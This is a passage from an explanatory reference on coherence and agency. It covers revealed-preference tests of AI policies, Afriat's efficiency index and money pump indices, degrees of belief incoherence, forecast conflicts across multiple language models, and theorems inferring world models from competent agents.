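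Wentworth's earlier post *Coherence of Caches and Agents* uses this calculation to test software without knowing its goal. In the post's example, a player holds a whole number between 0 and 99 and has ten turns to change it. On each turn the player can double the number if it is divisible by 5, add 2, subtract 1, or apply a rule that halves even numbers and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1. Only the final number scores, and the scores can be anything. From 23, the four moves lead to 23 (the doubling move does nothing), 25, 22 and 70. Whatever the scores are, it must be true that

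$$V(23,5) = \max\{V(23,6),\,V(25,6),\,V(22,6),\,V(70,6)\}.$$

Suppose a program has learned a table of these values, and the table gives 40 for the number 23 at turn 5. For the four numbers that the player can reach at turn 6, it gives 31, 35, 28 and 44. The value at turn 5 should have been 44, the largest of these, so the table is wrong whatever the final scores are. An inspector can discover this from those five entries. Q-learning, a standard training method, produces value functions that an engineer could check in this way.

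### What inconsistent choices imply

Many AI systems have no table of values to inspect, so the 2024 theorem uses only the policy. For example, a courier can start from a north or south depot, and from either one can go next to a bridge or a tunnel. Under the courier's policy, the courier goes to the bridge from the north depot and to the tunnel from the south depot. Wentworth and Lorell call this an inconsistent revealed preference, because the courier sometimes chooses the bridge over the tunnel and sometimes the reverse.

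If the policy is optimal, the choice at the north depot means that the bridge is worth at least as much as the tunnel, and the choice at the south depot means that the tunnel is worth at least as much as the bridge. The two must therefore have equal value.

This equality carries over to the final states. Suppose the policy ends in Memphis if it starts from the bridge, and in Chicago if it starts from the tunnel. An optimal policy always obtains the best final value within reach, so the bridge is worth as much as Memphis and the tunnel as much as Chicago. Memphis and Chicago must then have equal value too. If another inconsistency links Chicago to New York, all three cities must have equal value. When a policy's inconsistencies link all the final states in this way, the policy can be optimal only if every final state has the same value, in which case every other policy is optimal too.

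The post's own example is a policy of never moving. Suppose the traveller can get from any of the three cities to any other in a day but always stays put.

- Staying in Memphis requires Memphis to be worth at least as much as New York and Chicago.
- Staying in New York requires New York to be worth at least as much as Memphis and Chicago.
- Staying in Chicago requires Chicago to be worth at least as much as Memphis and New York.

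All three values must therefore be equal. The incoherent traveller here is the one who won't move, unlike the one in the money pump, who kept moving. Wentworth and Lorell consider it an advantage that nobody offers this traveller any trades, since critics of money pumps often object that nobody will try to exploit a real machine. The theorem shows that no goal about the final city explains the traveller's behaviour. It doesn't show that the traveller is irrational, because an agent with preferential gaps between the cities could stay put without making a mistake by its own standards.

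Wentworth and Lorell also sketch a proof of the converse. They group together final states whose values must be equal. If there are at least two groups, they rank the groups by which ones the policy chooses over others. The ranking can't be circular, because a circle would force the groups in it to have equal values, and they would have been a single group. Giving higher-ranked groups higher values then makes every choice the policy makes optimal.

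This proof works only if longer cycles count as inconsistencies, as well as direct reversals. In an example from *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, a system always swaps a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie. If the system has to choose at random between equally good options, its fixed choices can't be ties, so no value function fits them. If it can break ties in any way, the three foods must have equal value, but the system may still have preferences about other things. The 2024 theorem allows ties of this kind.

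A policy must be very inconsistent to fail the theorem's test outright. If there is one final state that the policy never ends in, wherever it starts, then the policy is optimal when that state has value 0 and all the others have value 1. For example, a courier who wanders aimlessly but never ends the day in the river passes, with staying out of the river as the goal. Most real systems would pass in a similar way. The groups are more informative than the overall verdict because they show which differences between outcomes the agent cannot be pursuing. A tester can prove that two outcomes belong in the same group by finding the right inconsistent choices, but proving that they belong in different groups requires knowing the policy's choices in every state.

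### Why the steps along the way must have no value

The theorem rules out no policy if one can freely choose rewards for the intermediate steps. Suppose the traveller who never moves gets 2 points for each day spent staying put. The final values lie between 0 and 1, so moving on any day forfeits 2 points and can gain at most 1. Staying put is now optimal even if Memphis is worth more than Chicago. A similar reward can make any other policy optimal.

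A comment under *Coherence of Caches and Agents* gives another form of Shah's construction, showing that rewards can also justify any table of values. The reward for each state and time is set to the table's value minus the best value available at the next step. Every entry then satisfies the backward calculation with rewards included, so an inspector can no longer find any errors.

Wentworth has said that the theorem could allow a few rewards along the way, as long as there are long stretches without any. During such a stretch the agent acts only for a later outcome, so its choices have to be consistent with one another. Wentworth and Lorell compare this to an electric field. Someone who can place charges anywhere can produce any field, but in a region without charges only certain fields are possible.

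Shah's objection came up again in September 2025, in the forum post *What do people mean when they say that something will become more ...*, which used chess as its example. If a chess program's utility function is simply a list of the moves it prefers in each position, then Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, maximizes utility just as well as Stockfish, a much stronger modern program. Wentworth replied by pointing to the toy theorem, and agreed that a reasonable utility function, in this sense, depends on some future state of the world, which a list of preferred moves does not. If only the result of the game counts, Deep Blue is the worse maximizer because it would lose more games.

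### How much error the theorem tolerates

Wentworth and Lorell say that the theorem extends easily to approximate optimality, but they only sketch how, and *Coherence of Caches and Agents* doesn't include a full derivation either. The derivation below is this reference's own.

Let u be the value of a final state, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that each choice moves the agent to a state whose value is at most ε below the highest available. Let A and B be two states between which the policy chooses inconsistently, with h steps left after the agent reaches either one, and let F(A) and F(B) be the final states that the policy reaches from them.

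1. Choosing A over B requires $V(A) \ge V(B) - \varepsilon$, and choosing B over A requires $V(B) \ge V(A) - \varepsilon$. The values of A and B therefore differ by at most ε.
2. Each of the h remaining steps loses at most ε. So $V(A) - h\varepsilon \le u(F(A)) \le V(A)$, and the same holds for B.
3. Combining these gives

$$|u(F(A)) - u(F(B))| \le (1+h)\,\varepsilon.$$

4. If a chain of k inconsistencies links two final states, each with at most h steps left, the gaps add up to at most $k(1+h)\,\varepsilon$.

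With ε = 0.01, h = 10 and k = 4, the bound is 4 × 11 × 0.01 = 0.44, so the agent could value one of the two final states up to 0.44 more than the other on a scale from 0 to 1. Setting ε to 0 gives the exact theorem. For a single inconsistency, no smaller bound holds in general, because the agent might lose ε when it chooses A and at every later step, but make no mistakes on the path through B.

The bound on the gap grows with the number of steps left, so the theorem is weaker for the long-range goals it is meant to cover. With ε = 0.01, the bound on the gap for an inconsistency 99 steps before the end is 1, which is no restriction. To keep the gap below 0.1 with 1,000 steps left, every choice would have to be within about 0.0001 of the best.

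The limit on the difference in value between two outcomes doesn't depend on the number of steps if the tolerance applies to the whole run. Suppose that, wherever it starts, the policy ends within δ of the best final value it could have reached, so that its regret is at most δ. From the north depot, the courier ended in Memphis but could have ended in Chicago, so Memphis is worth at least as much as Chicago minus δ. From the south depot, it ended in Chicago but could have ended in Memphis, so Chicago is worth at least as much as Memphis minus δ. One inconsistency therefore means that the two cities' values differ by at most δ, and a chain of k inconsistencies raises that limit to kδ.

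An engineer can also use this result in reverse. If two final states differ in value by d, and k inconsistencies link them, the policy must have regret of at least d/k from some starting point. If Memphis is worth 1 and Chicago 0.2, the courier who starts from the south depot loses 0.8 by ending in Chicago instead of Memphis.

That is close to obvious, and an engineer who already knows the values could simply measure the regret. The theorem is more useful when nobody knows the agent's goal. Suppose every pair of final states is linked by a chain of at most k inconsistencies. Then the policy has a regret of at least 1/k on every possible goal about those states, if the best state is worth 1 and the worst 0.

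### Histories and hidden information

An inconsistency can arise only if two different states lead to the same options. A commenter on *Coherence of Caches and Agents* noticed that this never happens if a language model's state is defined as the text so far. A language model writes by adding one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and adding a token to two different texts never produces the same text. No inconsistency can therefore arise, and every language model counts as coherent, however erratic it is.

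A tester can avoid this by deciding in advance which features of the state count. For a programming agent, these might be the project files when the agent finishes. Many different transcripts can lead to the same files. The proof still works as long as the files the agent can produce next depend only on the current files. The tester could then give the agent the same files with two different transcripts and see whether it produces different results.

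But transcripts also contain information, and an agent may have good reason to act on it. Suppose two couriers reach the same junction on the way to Memphis. One has heard on the radio that the bridge is closed and takes the tunnel, while the other has heard nothing and takes the bridge. Someone who recorded only their positions would see opposite choices between the same options and wrongly conclude that the couriers place equal value on where the two routes lead.

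Wentworth and Lorell consider the lack of uncertainty the most important limitation of their theorem. They say that it is easy to add randomness to the results of actions, but that the proof fails completely if the agent can't see the whole state. The value of being at the junction then depends on what the courier believes, so positions no longer have values of their own. A courier may also do something only to preserve information, such as writing a note, and this looks pointless to anyone who tracks only positions.

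The state could include the agent's beliefs, but Ngo pointed out that any finite stretch of behaviour can be justified by a strange enough belief. For example, a courier who crosses the same bridge forty times may believe that a gate will open on the forty-first crossing. A theorem that covers hidden information would therefore have to restrict the agent's beliefs or infer them from its choices. Wentworth and Lorell say they would ideally like to derive beliefs and values together.

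In October 2025 a reader suggested that incoherence might show up as local waste, such as backtracking and repeated work, which an observer could detect without knowing the agent's goal. Wentworth replied that the toy theorem was a small version of this idea and that the area was ready for someone to find more realistic theorems.

Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, allow for chance and replace the yes-or-no verdict with a number, but they assume that the reward is known. They study agents built from predictive models. The model learns from recorded behaviour, and the agent picks actions according to how likely they are to lead to success. However, the model predicts that the agent's later choices will resemble the recordings, when the agent will be aiming for success at those points too.

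In their example, a runner chooses between a ridge trail and a forest trail. The ridge trail later forks, with one branch leading to certain success and the other into a chasm. The forest trail gives a 3/4 chance of success whatever the runner does. If the recorded runners chose at random, half of those on the ridge succeeded. An agent that chooses trails in proportion to these success rates takes the ridge 40 per cent of the time. But this agent would always take the branch that leads to success, so it is certain to succeed on the ridge. Once it accounts for its own later choices, it takes the ridge 4/7 of the time, or about 57 per cent.

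Karwowski and Douglas measure incoherence by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. They compare the agent's actual choices with the choices it would make if it correctly anticipated its own behaviour. In the example, the correction reduces incoherence from about 0.06 to 0. They prove that repeating the correction removes all incoherence within as many rounds as the task has steps, and that retraining a model on its own actions reduces incoherence and improves its results. But the coherent runner still takes the forest trail 43 per cent of the time, so coherence in this sense doesn't mean choosing the best option. Because the measure needs a known reward, researchers can't use it to find out what an unfamiliar agent is trying to achieve.

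*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) does allow for hidden information, but it derives what an agent must know from how well the agent performs and does not infer the agent's goals from its choices. There still seems to be no theorem that recovers both beliefs and goals from a policy's choices.

### How far the theorem answers Shah and Ngo

The theorem counters the claim that calling something a utility maximizer is never informative, because some policies don't fit any goal once value is restricted to the final state. Wentworth and Lorell write that people who make the claim usually don't know what coherence is about, but they make an exception for Shah, who knew the claim was misleading on its own. In an earlier discussion with Wentworth, Shah had agreed that coherence has content if one knows what a system would do in every situation or has settled which resources matter.

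Shah's main point still stands, because the theorem assumes that the agent cares about the final state and gives no reason to expect this. Yudkowsky's argument about training does give a reason, and a fairly strong one for systems that developers train on the results of long tasks. But as Levine noted, a trained agent often does not adopt its reward as its goal, so developers would have to check whether each system cares about the final state.

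Ngo's question now has an exact answer for a small world that the agent can see completely. A policy is coherent if it is optimal for some assignment of values to final states that doesn't make them all equal. The definition covers the policy's behavior in every state, including states it has never reached. Engineers can test some of those unreached states by starting a trained model in them. *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* (2024), a project that Ngo mentored, proposed a different definition, based on how likely a policy is to result from choosing a reward function at random and optimizing it.

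Neither the theorem nor its approximate version determines which features of the world should count, and both exclude some of the goals that Ngo considered reasonable. Suppose an agent wants someone to read the book every year for a thousand years. It might find the same library in the same condition on two occasions but promote the book on only one, because on the other it remembered that a year had already passed without a reader. The theorem defines these choices as inconsistent, although they serve the goal.

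## Measures of how far behaviour is from coherent

Wentworth and Lorell only sketched how their theorem would treat a nearly optimal agent. Economists have had a coherence result with an explicit error term since 1973. It requires only a list of what somebody bought and at what prices. Statisticians later built similar measures for inconsistent beliefs, and in 2026 a similar measure was published for agents made up of several language models.

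### Afriat's theorem

Suppose a shopper makes several trips to a shop and the prices change between trips. On trip $t$ the prices are $p^t$ and the shopper buys the basket $x^t$, which costs $p^t \cdot x^t$, the sum of each price times the quantity bought. If another basket $x^s$ would have cost the same or less at those prices, the purchase reveals that the shopper likes $x^t$ at least as much as $x^s$. If $x^s$ would have cost strictly less, the preference is strict, because the shopper could have bought $x^s$ and had money left over for more. The purchases conflict if these preferences form a cycle and at least one of them is strict. Economists call the absence of such cycles the generalized axiom of revealed preference.

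The economist Sidney Afriat showed that utility maximization asks nothing more than this of a finite list of purchases. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, set the theorem out as an equivalence. Each of these statements holds exactly when the others do:

- The purchases contain no conflict.
- Some continuous utility function that always rates more of a good above less of it gives each purchased basket at least as much utility as any other basket the shopper could have afforded on that trip.
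- There are numbers $\phi^t$ and positive numbers $\lambda^t$ such that, for every pair of trips, $\phi^s \le \phi^t + \lambda^t\, p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t)$.

Without the condition that more is better, a function that rated all baskets equal would fit any purchases, just as equal final values made every policy optimal in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem.

The numbers in the last statement are enough to build the utility function. Take $\phi^t$ as the utility of the basket from trip t and $\lambda^t$ as the value of an extra dollar on that trip, and define

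$$U(x) = \min_t \left[\phi^t + \lambda^t\, p^t \cdot (x - x^t)\right].$$

The inequalities imply that $U(x^t) = \phi^t$. If a basket cost no more than $x^t$ on trip $t$, the term for that trip is at most $\phi^t$, so that basket's utility cannot exceed the utility of the one the shopper took.

As an example of a conflict, suppose tea costs \$2 a tin and coffee \$1, and a shopper buys 4 tins of tea and 1 of coffee. On the next trip the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys 1 tin of tea and 4 of coffee. On each trip the shopper spent \$9 when the other basket would have cost \$6, so each purchase reveals a strict preference for the basket bought. The inequalities become $\phi^2 \le \phi^1 - 3\lambda^1$ and $\phi^1 \le \phi^2 - 3\lambda^2$. Adding them gives $0 \le -3(\lambda^1 + \lambda^2)$, which is impossible when $\lambda^1$ and $\lambda^2$ are both positive.

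This shopper buys mostly whichever drink is more expensive. A shopper who instead bought 1 tea and 7 coffees on the first trip, and 7 teas and 1 coffee on the second, would also spend \$9 each time, but the other basket would have cost \$15, so neither purchase shows which basket the shopper prefers. Setting both φs to 0 and both λs to 1 gives a utility function that fits these purchases, min(2a + b, a + 2b) − 9, where a and b are the numbers of tins of tea and coffee.

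### Two ways to score a conflict

Exact consistency is rare in long records, so Afriat added a tolerance in 1973. His method sets a number e between 0 and 1 and counts a purchase as revealing a preference only over baskets that would have cost at most e times what the shopper spent. As e falls, fewer comparisons count and the conflicts disappear. Afriat's efficiency index is the upper limit of the values of e at which no conflicts remain. The first shopper spent 9 on each trip, and the conflict lasts until 9e drops to 6, so the index is 2/3.

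The theorem still holds after this change. When e is 2/3, replacing $x^t$ with $e\,x^t$ turns the inequalities into $\phi^2 \le \phi^1$ and $\phi^1 \le \phi^2$, and equal values satisfy both. Polisson and Quah explain that if the index is 0.9, there is a well-behaved utility function on which the shopper could never have reached the same utility for materially less than 90 per cent of what they spent, and that no such function supports a substantially higher percentage. The theorem thus turns a measured departure from the axiom into a guarantee with a stated error, which is the form an engineer would want. A computer can find the index quickly by repeatedly halving the interval of possible values.

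Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, proposed a different score, the share of the shopper's spending that a trader could extract. For a cycle of n purchases, numbered in order and with purchase n + 1 meaning purchase 1 again, it is

$$\text{money pump index} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} p^i \cdot (x^i - x^{i+1})}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} p^i \cdot x^i}.$$

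A trader could buy each of the tea and coffee baskets for \$6 on the day it is cheap and sell it to the shopper for \$9 on the other day. The trader makes \$6 in total from the shopper's \$18 of spending, so the index is 1/3.

In this example the two scores agree, since 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. They can also differ greatly, because Afriat's index depends only on the comparison in a cycle that is easiest to remove, while the money pump index adds up the cost differences across the whole cycle. Echenique and colleagues construct a cycle of three purchases in which two of the rejected baskets cost the same as the chosen ones. In one version, the purchases cost 0.1, 0.1 and 1, and the basket rejected on the last trip would have cost 0.01. The slightest tolerance removes the first two comparisons, so Afriat's index is 1, as if the behaviour were perfectly coherent. The money pump index is 0.99/1.2, or about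 0.83.

Applied economists often say that a shopper with an efficiency index of 0.8 wastes 20 per cent of their income. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, rejects this reading and gives an example with an index of 0.8 in which the shopper would have saved 35 per cent by buying the same two baskets on the opposite days. Calling the spending wasteful also assumes that the shopper had a goal they could have reached for less money, but no utility function of the usual kind fits the choices exactly.

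Another example from Echenique matters more for ranking agents. Alice and Bob each switch between the same two sets of tastes. Over ten shopping periods, Alice follows one set nine times and the other once, while Bob alternates. Alice looks far more stable, yet both have an efficiency index of 0.8. The money pump index, averaged over the pairs of purchases that conflict, is also the same for both, because every such pair scores 0.3. But only 5 of Alice's 45 pairs of purchases conflict, compared with 25 of Bob's. A tester who reports how bad the conflicts are should therefore also report how common they are.

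### What grocery records showed

Echenique and colleagues applied their index to the food purchases of 494 households in a Midwestern American city between 1991 and 1993, grouped into 26 periods of four weeks. Of these households, 396 had at least one conflict, but most conflicts were small. The average index was about 6 per cent of food spending, or \$12.80 in a typical month.

Even that 6 per cent may not reflect any inconsistency in the shoppers. The records contain shelf prices, but some customers paid less with coupons, and an error in a price can make consistent purchases look like a conflict. The researchers took the spread of coupon discounts as the size of the error and found that it could account for all the conflicts. The way the test is built favours that answer, but they had to assume errors only a fifth as large before about 5 per cent of the conflicts could not be explained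 by error. Sampling noise in a language model's answers can produce false conflicts in the same way.

They also simulated households that divided their budgets among products at random. Only three or four of the 494 would have shown a conflict, so random shoppers would have looked much more rational than the real ones. This is probably because a shopper who spreads money at random over hundreds of products buys roughly the same mix every month. A good score therefore means little unless the tester knows what a mindless agent would score on the same budgets. The same applies to experiments that give language models such choices.

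The money pump index is hard to compute. With 26 purchases there are about 4.4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, so Echenique and colleagues looked only at cycles of two, three or four purchases. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues showed in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations: a Comment* that the mean and median over all cycles are computationally hard to find.

Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, avoids this problem by sampling. The method puts the purchases in a random order, closes every unbroken stretch of that order into a loop, and adds the remaining pairs. With 26 purchases, each random order gives 625 cycles. Short cycles turn up more often than long ones, so Kader calculates exactly how much more often and reduces their weight to match. The estimate therefore approaches the true mean as the number of random orders grows. Each order takes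 a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of purchases. On the same households, the average was 0.0607, compared with 0.0610 from short cycles alone. The method would work poorly for an agent whose only conflicts ran through very long cycles, because a random order would hardly ever contain one of those cycles.

### Degrees of incoherence in beliefs

Beliefs can also be more or less inconsistent. The agent that was 60 per cent confident both of rain and of no rain lost 20 cents for certain on its two \$1 tickets. But doubling the stakes would double the loss without making the beliefs any less consistent, so the loss alone can't measure inconsistency. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, divide the guaranteed loss by the size of the bets, and define the rate of incoherence as the highest ratio an opponent can achieve by choosing the stakes.

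Equal stakes are best for the opponent in this case. If one stake is at least 1.5 times the other, the agent no longer loses for certain, because the larger ticket might win. With equal stakes of \$1, the agent's certain loss of 20 cents gives a rate of 0.1 when divided by the total stake of \$2, and 0.2 when divided by the larger single stake. Schervish and colleagues also consider measuring each bet by the most that one side could lose on it, which is 60 cents for the agent and 40 cents for the opponent. Using the agent's maximum losses, the rate is about 0.17 if the two bets are added and 0.33 if only the largest is counted. Using the opponent's, it is 0.25 or 0.5. The same pair of beliefs can therefore score from 0.1 to 0.5, so figures from two studies are comparable only if both used the same convention.

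Some respected statistical methods are incoherent by this measure. A statistician who always tests hypotheses at the 5 per cent level, however precise the data, trades off different kinds of error in ways that no single set of probabilities can justify. Schervish and colleagues calculated a rate of incoherence of up to 0.083 in an example where one set of measurements is twice as noisy as the other. Because statisticians don't usually bet on their results, they treated the choice between tests as showing which bets the statistician would accept.

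An agent that can't be perfectly coherent will be open to some sure loss whatever it does, so the philosopher Julia Staffel asked what it gains by getting closer to coherence. Her answer, as Konek recounts it in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* (2022), is that some way of moving towards coherence always both makes the agent's beliefs more accurate and shrinks the sure loss.

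For example, Joshua gives a coin a 20 per cent chance of heads and a 20 per cent chance of tails. Staffel's approach moves both numbers towards the nearest consistent pair, which is 50 per cent each. The Brier score, a standard measure of inaccuracy, adds up the squared differences between the forecasts and what happened. When both numbers reach 50 per cent, the Brier score falls from 0.68 to 0.5 whichever way the coin lands, and the rate of sure loss falls from 0.3 to 0.

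Konek objects that this can make Joshua's decisions worse. Suppose Joshua knows that the coin really has a 20 per cent chance of heads. One bet pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and another pays −1 on heads and 6 on tails. With heads at 20 per cent, Joshua takes the second bet, which is worth 4.6 on average. After moving to 50 per cent, Joshua takes the first, which is worth 3.8. Removing all the incoherence this way lowers Joshua's average payoff by 0.8. Keeping heads at 20 per cent and raising tails to 80 would have removed it without that loss.

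The size of the sure loss is therefore a poor measure of how well beliefs serve an agent that has to act. Conspiracy theorists can be as coherent as the best forecasters. Konek keeps Staffel's strategy but replaces the sure loss with scoring rules that reflect how well beliefs guide decisions. He proves that some move towards coherence improves both accuracy and guidance if the scoring rules for the two are similar enough. Babic objects more generally that comparisons of rationality among incoherent agents depend too much on luck.

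### Agents built from several language models

Developers often split a task among several language model calls, each of which sees only its own part. Suppose either a Republican or a Democrat will win an election, and one model gives the Republican a 0.6 chance while another gives the Democrat a 0.6 chance. Neither model has contradicted itself, but the combined forecast is as inconsistent as the rain tickets.

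Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, measures such conflicts by distance. Write q for the combined forecast, a list of m probabilities, after each part has made its own answers consistent. Write M for the set of all lists that obey every known link between the questions. The compositional residual is

$$\varepsilon^* = \min_{r \in M} \lVert q - r \rVert_2,$$

the ordinary straight-line distance from q to the nearest consistent list. For the election, the nearest list is (0.5, 0.5), and the residual is √(0.1² + 0.1²), about 0.14. In the cases that Kotawala tests, a trader betting \$1 a question can lock in a profit of at most √m times the residual. Here that comes to 20 cents, the same loss as in the rain example.

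For any particular forecast, the residual is positive exactly when the combined list breaks a link. For agents that take each answer from a single part, Kotawala also proves when the residual can be positive. If no link crosses from one part to another, parts that are consistent on their own always combine into a consistent whole. If a link rules out combinations that the parts' own rules allow, some sets of answers are consistent within each part but inconsistent together. Asking every model every question and averaging their consistent answers avoids the problem, but with four models it takes four times as many queries.

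To see how often this happens, Kotawala took 1,876 groups of linked forecasting questions and randomly assigned each question to one of four mid-sized models: Claude Haiku 4.5, two small versions of GPT-5.4, and Llama 3.3 70B. Some groups repeated the same questions with a different assignment of models. Each model's own forecasts were consistent over the whole group, so any conflict came from mixing the models.

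| Link between the questions | Groups with a positive residual |
|---|---|
| Exactly one of several outcomes will happen | 94% |
| One event is the opposite of the other | 66% |
| One event happens if either of two others does | 43% |
| One event happens only if two others both do | 33% |

The average residual was 0.118 for the first kind of link and 0.058 for the last. Differences between the models account for part of this, but 22 to 60 per cent of the residual remained when all four parts were separate runs of Claude Haiku. Larger models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick) had no fewer conflicts on the first kind of question, with a positive residual in 98 per cent of cases, but the average residual fell from 0.118 to 0.072.

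Most of these runs simulate how an agent might share out its questions. In a smaller test, a planning model chose which specialist should answer each of 20 sets of questions and wrote the instructions. The average residual was 0.113, roughly half the 0.231 from random assignment, but the answers within every set were still inconsistent.

Giving the models web search results raised the average residual slightly, from 0.260 to 0.283, and telling them that the outcomes were mutually exclusive lowered it to 0.066. Having another model combine the answers lowered it to 0.028. A strong reasoning model that could call the specialists repeatedly removed all conflicts in 200 trials, using nearly seven calls per question. Replacing the forecast with the nearest consistent set of probabilities also removes them, in about a millisecond. When exactly one outcome must happen, this usually means subtracting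 the same amount from every probability so that they add up to 1.

Kotawala then tested whether the conflicts cost bettors money, using 1,770 bets on questions with known answers. A bettor who divided money in proportion to the forecasts gained 0.115 on a natural-logarithm scale by using the repaired forecasts, which is typically about 12 per cent more money per bet. Bettors with stricter rules, which already correct for inconsistency, gained almost nothing (0.006), so an inconsistent forecast loses money only if whatever acts on it fails to correct the inconsistency.

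The loss grew with the residual. The half of the bets with residuals of 0.004 or less had no measurable loss, while the quarter with residuals above 0.154 lost 0.221 per bet. Kotawala therefore recommends intervening when the residual passes about 0.15, and reports that this threshold flags 25 per cent of bets, catches 91 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the rest.

However, the reported rates are inconsistent. If 91 per cent of harmful bets lie above the threshold and 97 per cent of harmless ones lie below it, a random harmful bet must have a higher residual than a random harmless one at least 88 per cent of the time. The paper reports only 77.5 per cent for betting losses, but 97.4 per cent for losses on the Brier score, which the residual partly determines by construction. The threshold figures probably describe the Brier score, and the residual predicts betting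 losses less reliably than they imply.

The method depends on somebody stating the links. This is manageable when an agent's parts exchange answers in a fixed format, because a developer can specify, for example, that four fields must add up to 1. It doesn't work on free-form reasoning, where nobody has listed which claims bear on which others, and Kotawala leaves open the problem of recovering links from such text. Checking the parts two at a time is no substitute, because it can miss conflicts among three or more. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, describes three agents that record one beam's length in different units. Each pair can have a conversion that works in both directions, yet converting the length through all three and back to the first unit changes it. The traveller with cyclic preferences had the same problem, since the cycle doesn't show up when only two cities are compared.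 In public data sets that match terms between databases, Heng found conflicts that pairwise checks could not detect in 23 of 45 networks.

A residual of zero also doesn't mean the forecasts are right, and Kotawala warns operators against relying on it alone. For example, with Joshua's coin, the nearest consistent list to (0.2, 0.2) is (0.5, 0.5), so the repair would make the same change that led Joshua to the worse bet.

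### From a score to the next choice

All these scores are computed from choices or forecasts that already exist. Kotawala also gives a test that runs while an agent works and raises an alarm once the evidence of inconsistency is strong enough, with a fixed limit on the chance of a false alarm. When run separately on each of the four mid-sized models, the test raised an alarm for Llama after 16 groups of questions and had raised none for Claude Haiku after 603. But the test covers only the forecasts made so far, so the lack of an alarm does not limit what the next forecast will be.

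A score gives little information about the next purchase. The consistent shopper bought 1 tea and 7 coffees when tea was expensive, and 7 teas and 1 coffee when coffee was expensive. Suppose that on a third trip both cost \$1 a tin, the shop sells part tins, and the shopper has \$8 to spend. Buying less than 1 tin of tea would conflict with the earlier purchases, because that basket would have cost less than \$9 on the first trip, when the shopper turned it down. The same goes for less than 1 tin of coffee. Every split from 1 tea and 7 coffees to 7 teas and 1 coffee, three quarters of the possible splits, is compatible with a perfect score. Ruling out the rest requires assuming that the shopper will stay consistent.

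The shopper with an index of 2/3 could spend the \$8 on any mix of tea and coffee, including only tea or only coffee, and the index would still be 2/3. At that tolerance, each earlier purchase reveals a preference only over baskets that would have cost \$6 or less. Any 8 tins would have cost at least \$8 on either trip, so no earlier purchase reveals a preference over the new basket and no new cycle can form. Predicting the purchase would take a further assumption about what the shopper wants, and checking whether that assumption holds in a new setting would take separate evidence.

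## Theorems that infer a world model from competent performance

Consistency scores describe how an agent's choices fit together, but not how capable the agent is. Engineers usually find it easier to measure how often a system completes its tasks, and several theorems published since 2024 use that kind of measure as their starting point. They show that an agent that performs well enough on a wide enough range of tasks must have a world model, meaning enough information to predict the effects of its actions.

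Wentworth's 2021 forum post, *Selection Theorems: A Program for Understanding Agents*, proposed looking for results of this kind. Training and competition favour agents that perform well, so a theorem that derives some inner structure from good performance would apply to whatever agents survive. Nayebi, who took up the name, points out that classical control theory shows that an agent can act optimally by keeping track of its beliefs, but not that it has to.

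Two older results do not establish that a competent agent has a world model, though they may appear to. The first is Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 theorem, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models* that the proof shows only that, under strong assumptions, such a regulator responds to each state in a fixed way. A regulator that does the same thing in every state also meets this condition. The second, Savage's theorem, does attribute beliefs to an agent, but it may be possible to fit beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts at random, so those beliefs need not have anything to do with the world.

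### Finding the point where an agent switches

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt took the first step in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). Levine explains their method with the example of an agent that chooses between two treatments. A hidden trait determines which treatment can work on a patient, and the agent's only aim is to cure the patient. An experimenter sets the share α of patients with the trait, tells the agent the value of α, and watches which treatment the agent chooses as α rises.

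Suppose a fraction α of patients have the trait. Treatment A works only on them and cures a fraction p, while treatment B works only on the others and cures a fraction q. The overall cure rates are αp for A and (1 − α)q for B. If a perfect agent switches from B to A at α = 0.4, the two rates must be equal there, so 0.4p = 0.6q and p = 1.5q. Other experiments give more equations, eventually enough to solve for every unknown.

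Richens and Everitt proved that, for almost all decision problems of a certain type, an agent's choices determine an approximate causal model, a record of which factors influence which and how strongly. The agent must have a regret of at most δ after each of a family of changes to its surroundings, including changes that hide some of its observations. The model's error is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The changes matter because an agent can perform well in one setting without a causal model. A thermostat can keep a room warm without a model of what its output does, but it would chill a cold room if someone connected that output to an air conditioner instead of a heater.

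The agent has to know what the experimenter changed. Its decision also can't affect the factors that determine its score, which rules out plans with several steps.

### Goals with many steps

Richens and colleagues removed that last restriction. Their agent sees the full state of its environment and chooses from a finite set of actions. P is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. This probability doesn't change over time or depend on earlier states and actions. The agent can get from any state to any other.

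The last condition excludes permanent changes, so the theorem doesn't cover a robot that someone can switch off for good or that can break something beyond repair, although such events matter most for safety.

The agent receives a goal and acts on it. The simplest goals are to reach some state or take some action now, at the next step, or eventually. More complex goals combine these in sequence or as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

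The theorem assumes that, for every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible robot would succeed 60 per cent of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 54 per cent of the time. Richens and colleagues call δ the failure rate, but it measures the agent's shortfall relative to the best possible agent. The theorem doesn't assume that the agent's preferences satisfy any axioms.

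Suppose we want to know what a warehouse robot's behaviour implies about a sticking door, which opens on some pushes and not on others. We give the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- raise the left arm, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times
- raise the right arm, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times

The arms have no effect on the door. They only show which alternative the robot has chosen.

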